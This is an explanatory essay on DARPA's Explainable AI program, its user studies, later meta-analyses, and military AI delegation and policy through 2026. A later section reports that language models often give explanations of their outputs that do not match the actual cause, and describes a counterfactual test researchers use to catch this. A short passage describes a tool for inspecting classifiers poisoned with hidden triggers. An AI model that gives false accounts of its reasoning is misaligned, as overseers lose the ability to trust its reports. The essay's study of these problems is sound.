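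The researchers had built those faults into the helper, making it fail in about a third of the waves according to fixed rules. Under one rule, it walked toward the enemy without shooting if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the number of marines was odd. A player who learns that rule knows exactly when to take over. The Amidar agent's failures followed no rule that anyone could state so briefly. The StarCraft II result therefore shows that people can use a true and simple account of a machine's weaknesses, if one exists.

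Even then, wrong ideas persisted. Some players decided after a few failures that the helper was terrible and avoided it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. One said, "It is scared of the big enemies." To overcome such ideas, the researchers had participants read explanations aloud and reflect on them several times before exploring on their own.

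### Advice, examples and accuracy

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, let users correct a machine as well as question it. They gave a self-driving system advice as written rules, which could supply knowledge the system had missed in training. A hypothetical rule would be to slow down beside a stopped school bus. Turek reported that advice improved both safety and trust. The safety gain matters because it would be a mistake to trust a car more if it drove no better. Advice also partly answers the last of Gunning's six questions, how a user can correct an error.

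Researchers at Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare to apply their example-based explanations to software that looks for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, in medical images. They choose the examples through Bayesian teaching, a method that selects those most likely to lead a learner to the right conclusion about the machine. Radiologists in the study predicted the software's answer more successfully than they identified the condition. They had learned something about the machine, but this result does not show whether they made better diagnoses with its help.

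Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for inspecting classifiers that an attacker has "poisoned" during training, so that a hidden trigger makes them give wrong answers. Turek wrote that a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020 did on their own. Here the user was checking a system before anyone relied on it and had time to experiment.

Explanation techniques also improved a machine's own accuracy. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018), in *Guided Zoom*, took an image classifier's three most likely answers and located the part of the picture that supported each one. Their software compared this evidence with the evidence for the same answers in the training images, and could then replace the classifier's first choice. Turek credited the technique to the Berkeley team and gave these results:

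| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy with Guided Zoom | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

These gains are evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, since a method developed for explanation made the classifier more accurate. They don't show that the classifier became easier to understand, because the software used the evidence without a person having to read it. *PCNN* (2023), a later paper on classifying birds, cars and dogs, reports that explanations based on similar examples raised accuracy for both people and machines.

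### When explanations slowed experts down

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which explanations helped some users and hindered others. Participants built a house in the video game Minecraft with a robot partner that gathered and crafted materials. The study was separate from the XAI program. It lists MIT Lincoln Laboratory, NASA and Konica Minolta as funders and acknowledges a US Air Force contract.

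First, 48 people watched the game with no explanation, with a short phrase about what the robot was doing, or with a decision tree showing how it chose its actions. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people did the building themselves while the explanations appeared on their screens. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation. The decision tree did not make them faster. The 17 faster players, the experts, took longer with explanations than without, and those who saw the robot's whole decision process were slower than those who saw part of it.

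The researchers suggest that experts already had a good idea of what the robot would do, so reading about it took them more time than it saved. Inaccurate explanations can't be the cause, because the researchers had written the robot's rules as decision trees and displayed those same trees. They divided the players into experts and novices after the fact, based on building speed, and both groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

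Overall, participants still rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, even though it was the same robot. The XAI program's first lesson, that users prefer explanations, therefore does not indicate whether explanations help them.

Timing may be why explanations helped the StarCraft II players but hurt the Minecraft experts. The StarCraft II players studied them between games, while the Minecraft experts had to read them as they worked. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) similarly argues for reviewing a machine's behavior after a task, because communication during the task can make a team perform worse.

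### From the laboratory to the field

Experiments like these can isolate the effect of explanations, which experience in the field rarely does, but their conditions are unlike combat. About 85 percent of the program's participants worked alone online. Oregon State's volunteers received $20 and had at least eight minutes for each decision. A soldier under fire and short of sleep might have only seconds, which would make explanations less useful than in the laboratory. But the soldier might also have trained with the same machine for months, which would make explanations more useful. The experiments therefore don't show whether explanations would be more or less useful in combat.

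Errors are also likely to be rarer in the field. The StarCraft II helper failed in about a third of the waves, which gave players a strong reason to study it. If a machine failed once in 100 uses, a person would have about a 74 percent chance of seeing no failure in the first 30 uses. Some users would probably stop reading the explanations before the machine first failed.

Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, a promotional page, opens with a small-unit leader who must decide whether to trust an unmanned ground vehicle while defending a position. The company, whose contract was worth close to $8 million, proposed that such leaders study explanations in training. That is a reasonable way to apply what it learned, but the evidence on the page comes from pictures of pedestrians and a computer game. A closer test would have military crews use the same machine for months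 of exercises, with only some crews receiving explanations and the machine failing as rarely as it would in service.

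## How the program and its premise have been judged since

The people who ran the XAI program were among the first to assess it. In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) wrote that it had spurred research both inside and outside the teams DARPA funded. The program left a public toolkit of code, papers and lessons. Learning to explain itself sometimes makes a system perform better, and they suggested this may be because the extra feedback in training pushes it toward a better internal representation of the world.

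Besides giving up the computer model of explanation, they conceded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and no existing software could adapt to such a wide range of people. Researchers also still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works. This makes the program's successes less certain, because each team had largely decided for itself what counted as a success.

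All four authors had managed, evaluated or supported the program, so their article is an informed account by insiders rather than an independent audit. *XAI* (2022), a page from the Department of Defense's testing office, summarizes the project and is not an audit either.

Turek discussed explainable AI again in March 2024, in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (CSIS, 2024), he credited the XAI program with advancing the research community but said, "I still feel like there's a lot of work that needs to be done." He mentioned no military use of the program's results, though he named two other programs whose tools DARPA had passed to the Pentagon's AI offices, one for detecting faked media and one for defending AI systems against deception.

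### What the pooled experiments show

Researchers outside the program have since run many more user studies. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 33 of them in a meta-analysis. In each study, people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag compared people who saw an AI system's answers with explanations to people who decided unaided (4,589 participants) and to people who saw only the answers (7,706 participants).

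To put different tasks on one scale, Haag divided each difference in average scores by the spread of individual scores:

effect = (average with explanations − average without) ÷ standard deviation

Explained AI answers raised scores by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of answers without explanations, so most of the benefit apparently comes from having the answer. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, these gains would be about 5 points and 1 point.

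Even the smaller gain may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for example whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they had dropped participants afterward. The weaker the study, the more explanations seemed to help:

| Studies comparing explained answers with answers alone | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | Yes |
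| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |

Without the high-risk studies, the effect is 0.07 (95 percent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15), which is compatible with no effect. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that list the most important inputs, counterfactual explanations and explanations by similar examples.

Arithmetic partly explains the small average effect. Suppose that, over 1,000 questions, a machine is right 90 percent of the time and a user deciding alone is right 70 percent of the time. If the user rejects 60 of the machine's 100 errors and 90 of its 900 right answers, they get 105 of those 150 questions right, 15 more than if they had accepted the machine's answers. Accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, which is an effect of 0.15 on the same assumption about spread. Useful explanations might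 therefore show only a small effect in a pooled result, although the sounder studies found an effect smaller than 0.15.

Haag also left out some of the settings in which explanations had seemed most helpful. To keep the studies comparable, the analysis excluded experiments that tested the same people under several conditions and experiments in which people did not have the explanation during the task. Both rules would exclude the XAI program's StarCraft II experiment, where players studied explanations between games. The pooled result applies best to someone who reads an explanation while deciding, like Walker's warfighter, and provides little evidence about a crew that reviews a mission afterward.

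Explanations did not help professionals doing their own kind of work either, in Chen and Talwalkar (2023), *Are model explanations useful in practice?* Fraud analysts judged past online purchases for which the researchers already knew which were fraudulent. Sometimes the analysts saw only the model's score, and sometimes they also saw an explanation from one of three popular methods, including LIME, a form of model induction. Walker had objected to machines that give an answer with only a probability, but in this study none of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions over the score alone.

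Chen and Talwalkar's second experiment was a stand-in for assigning scientific papers to reviewers. Participants had to find the article that matched a summary, and explanation software highlighted parts of the text. Most people who saw the highlights thought they helped, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, the software failed to highlight a phrase about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

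The researchers then built a tool that highlighted similar passages in the two texts. People did better with it than with either the explanations or the scores alone, although it showed nothing about the model's reasoning. Evidence can help a person check an answer even if the machine did not use it. An intelligence analyst might gain more from seeing the video frames that show a truck than from a map of the pixels that influenced the network.

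### Verification as an alternative

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues want the field to stop trying to explain black boxes to users. Their position paper from February 2026, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, has about 50 authors from universities and companies. They object to explanations made after the fact, usually by a second, simpler model that stands in for the first.

They argue that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed, while the model remains a black box. If the simple model matched the original completely, people could read the simple one, and the original would no longer be a black box. Any mismatch means the explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where, so it doesn't give users good grounds for trusting a model that remains opaque.

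An explanation can be faithful enough for a purpose, so this argument proves less than it seems to. The simple model in the StarCraft II experiment was not a perfect copy of the helper, but it was close enough for players to use the information it gave. The dilemma is more serious in unusual situations, where a simple model fitted to ordinary cases is most likely to be wrong and a user most needs a warning.

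Afroogh and colleagues also cite a review by Hoffman of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, which he selected from 165 articles because they contained real machine-generated explanations. Hoffman sorted the explanations into seven categories, from those that point out surface features to those that adapt as they interact with the user. Developers used the interactive kind least, although it helped people most in making sense of a system. Afroogh and colleagues take this as evidence that the field is in trouble. It could equally mean that developers have been building the wrong explanations, especially since the XAI program found that letting users advise a system raised trust more than explanations alone.

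They hold DARPA partly responsible, because its program brought after-the-fact explanation into the mainstream and made interpretable models an afterthought. They name LIME as a technique the program funded. But Gunning and colleagues list LIME among the ideas other researchers were already developing in 2015, and interpretable models were one of the three routes DARPA proposed.

Afroogh and colleagues propose verification instead of explanation. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the system if it performed well enough. People could then rely on it without understanding it, as Highnam's driver relies on the brakes. DARPA has also pursued this approach. Turek told CSIS about a program that sought guarantees for learning systems. Its researchers used a real plane to test one such system, which was designed to avoid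 other aircraft.

The best defense of explanation is that a good one could show a user that the machine is responding to the wrong thing in conditions that certification tests didn't cover. As Walker knew, tests cover only the conditions that testers thought of. There is limited evidence that users do notice such errors, although Turek had reported that explanations help more when the AI is wrong.

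Support is firmer for using explanations to find faults before deployment. Afroogh and colleagues accept that the tools are useful for debugging. The Charles River team discovered how brittle its Amidar agent was only because its attempts to explain the agent kept failing. But these users were engineers with weeks to spare, whereas DARPA designed the program for people who depend on a system in their work.

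Explanations may also matter after something goes wrong. A certificate might establish that a system errs once in 1,000 cases, but investigators still have to find out why it erred in a particular case and who should have prevented it. Turek told CSIS that policymakers also need an account of a system's whole pattern of decisions. An unfaithful explanation could be worse than none for assigning responsibility, because it might direct blame at the wrong person.

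### Language models and faithful reasons

When DARPA planned the program, the difficulty was getting a neural network to produce any explanation for its output. Large language models now produce fluent explanations on request. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek for CSIS, said that such an explanation often "bears no resemblance to the actual cause" of the output. He said the real problem was getting a true explanation, although it had been framed as getting an explanation at all.

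Turek replied that people also make up reasons for their actions afterward. Allen recalled experiments in which researchers stimulated a person's brain to make their nose itch, and the person scratched it and blamed a gust of wind. A machine's account of its reasons still needs checking, and the comparison is a reason to check people's accounts too.

A researcher can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing a suspected cause. Suppose a language model recommends evacuating one of two wounded soldiers first and cites his low blood pressure. The researcher swaps the names of the soldiers' units and keeps the medical facts the same. If the model now picks the other soldier, the unit affected the choice, and an explanation that mentions only blood pressure has left out a decisive factor. Repeating the test over many cases shows how often this happens. A model that passes may still be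 influenced by factors it doesn't mention, because the researcher can test only the ones they think of.

Some developers limit how much depends on a model's own account of its reasoning. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the DARPA contractor Kitware, describes decision software for battlefield medicine. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects certain priorities and writes out its reasoning, but a formula, not the model, then selects the option closest to a target. If the target for a priority is 0.8 and the model rates two options at 0.3 and 0.7, the formula picks the second.

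Anyone can check that last step, so its explanation is exact. The language model still produces the ratings, and the reasoning it writes for them may not reflect how it chose them. Kitware presents this written reasoning as a way to build trust, but a fluent explanation could build trust even if it were false.

The way a system presents information can also affect how much people delegate to it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) examined people's willingness to delegate tasks to AI that handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger level of delegation were about 15 times higher. People were also more willing to delegate when information was presented with a graph, even after the researchers allowed for trust. The graph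 did not reliably change how often trust and delegation were mismatched. The estimated odds ratio was 1.33, with an interval from 0.55 to 3.23, which is consistent with either improvement or harm. The study measured stated intentions, and people may act differently when a mistake has consequences.

### DARPA's work on shared priorities

DARPA kept Walker's goal of partnership after he left. Kathleen Fisher, then director of its Information Innovation Office, discussed how to make AI "a true partner to people," according to DARPA's *How to create AI technology we can trust* (2023). Her office wanted AI that people could trust with their lives "and not be foolish to do so." The last phrase requires the machine to deserve that trust, which is a higher standard than people feeling comfortable with it.

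In the Moment, a program DARPA announced in March 2022, took a different approach to trust. It concerned decisions with no single right answer, such as whom to treat first after a battle. DARPA (2022) planned to score how closely an algorithm's decisions match a particular person's, and hoped the score would predict whether users trust the algorithm. The premise is that people delegate more readily to someone who shares their priorities, whether or not that person explains each choice.

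In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results for 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They first measured priorities such as how strongly each person favored patients from their own unit or put their own safety first. Each participant then saw decisions by AI systems that matched these priorities closely, matched them poorly, or were not designed around them. Participants rated their trust in each system and chose which they would rather delegate to.

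Alignment predicted trust only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers tested one priority at a time and 0.23 when they combined several, so alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. Still, delegators picked the aligned system over the unaligned baseline in 85 percent of forced choices, which matches the target Kitware gives for the program's second phase. A forced choice shows which system someone prefers, but not how strongly they prefer it or whether they would rather make the decision themselves.

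According to DARPA (2023), Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would develop the algorithms, and a separate contractor, CACI, would run the evaluation. But two of McVay's co-authors are Kitware employees, so the results are not fully independent.

A higher alignment score does not make trust appropriate. A medic who favors his own unit will probably prefer a machine that does the same, even if he ought to treat the most urgent case first. A machine with the same priorities as the medic can also misjudge who is bleeding to death. Where no answer is right, researchers can't measure trust by counting the errors a user catches. They would need some outside standard, such as medical rules or the judgment of a panel.

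British researchers used the program's tools in trials with military medics in October 2025. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and were told only afterward that it was an AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK's defense science laboratory. This kept their attitudes toward machines from affecting their answers. Medics in service would know they were working with an AI and might delegate less to it. By March 2026, Dstl had announced the trials' design but no results.

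DARPA (2024) described the aim as algorithms that people trust to "independently make decisions in difficult domains." The second phase, which began in April 2025, extended the work to cybersecurity and sought what Kitware calls "human-off-the-loop delegation." Walker had wanted a person to make any decision to kill. Triage involves no weapon, but a patient may die because a machine chose to treat others first. If nobody reviews the machine's choices as they happen, an explanation can help only in training or afterward.

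### Pentagon policy in 2026

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, put speed ahead of explanation in its January 2026 AI strategy. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to make it possible to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, and included obstacles in testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove.

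In the memo's passage on "responsible AI," Hegseth asked for models without ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers, and without usage restrictions that limit lawful military applications. He did not require systems to explain their answers. The closest he came was to ask for "interpretable results" from one project on deterrence. He also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

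Replacing systems quickly also makes them harder to verify. Experts need time to build a record of a system's performance, and a new model may fail in different places from the old one. Hegseth asked for continuous field experiments and measures of each system's effect on missions, which could supply some of that record. But he also wanted to judge systems by how much people use them. Usage shows how much people rely on a system, but not whether they should, so a system that people trust too much would score well.

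President Trump later directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. In October, the Pentagon issued purchasing guidance to support his directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality," as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Truthful answers do not guarantee faithful explanations, since a model can identify a tank correctly and still give a false account of how it did so.

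Written rules may also have limited effect. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's report from the same month. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons projects, do not always closely follow its guidelines.
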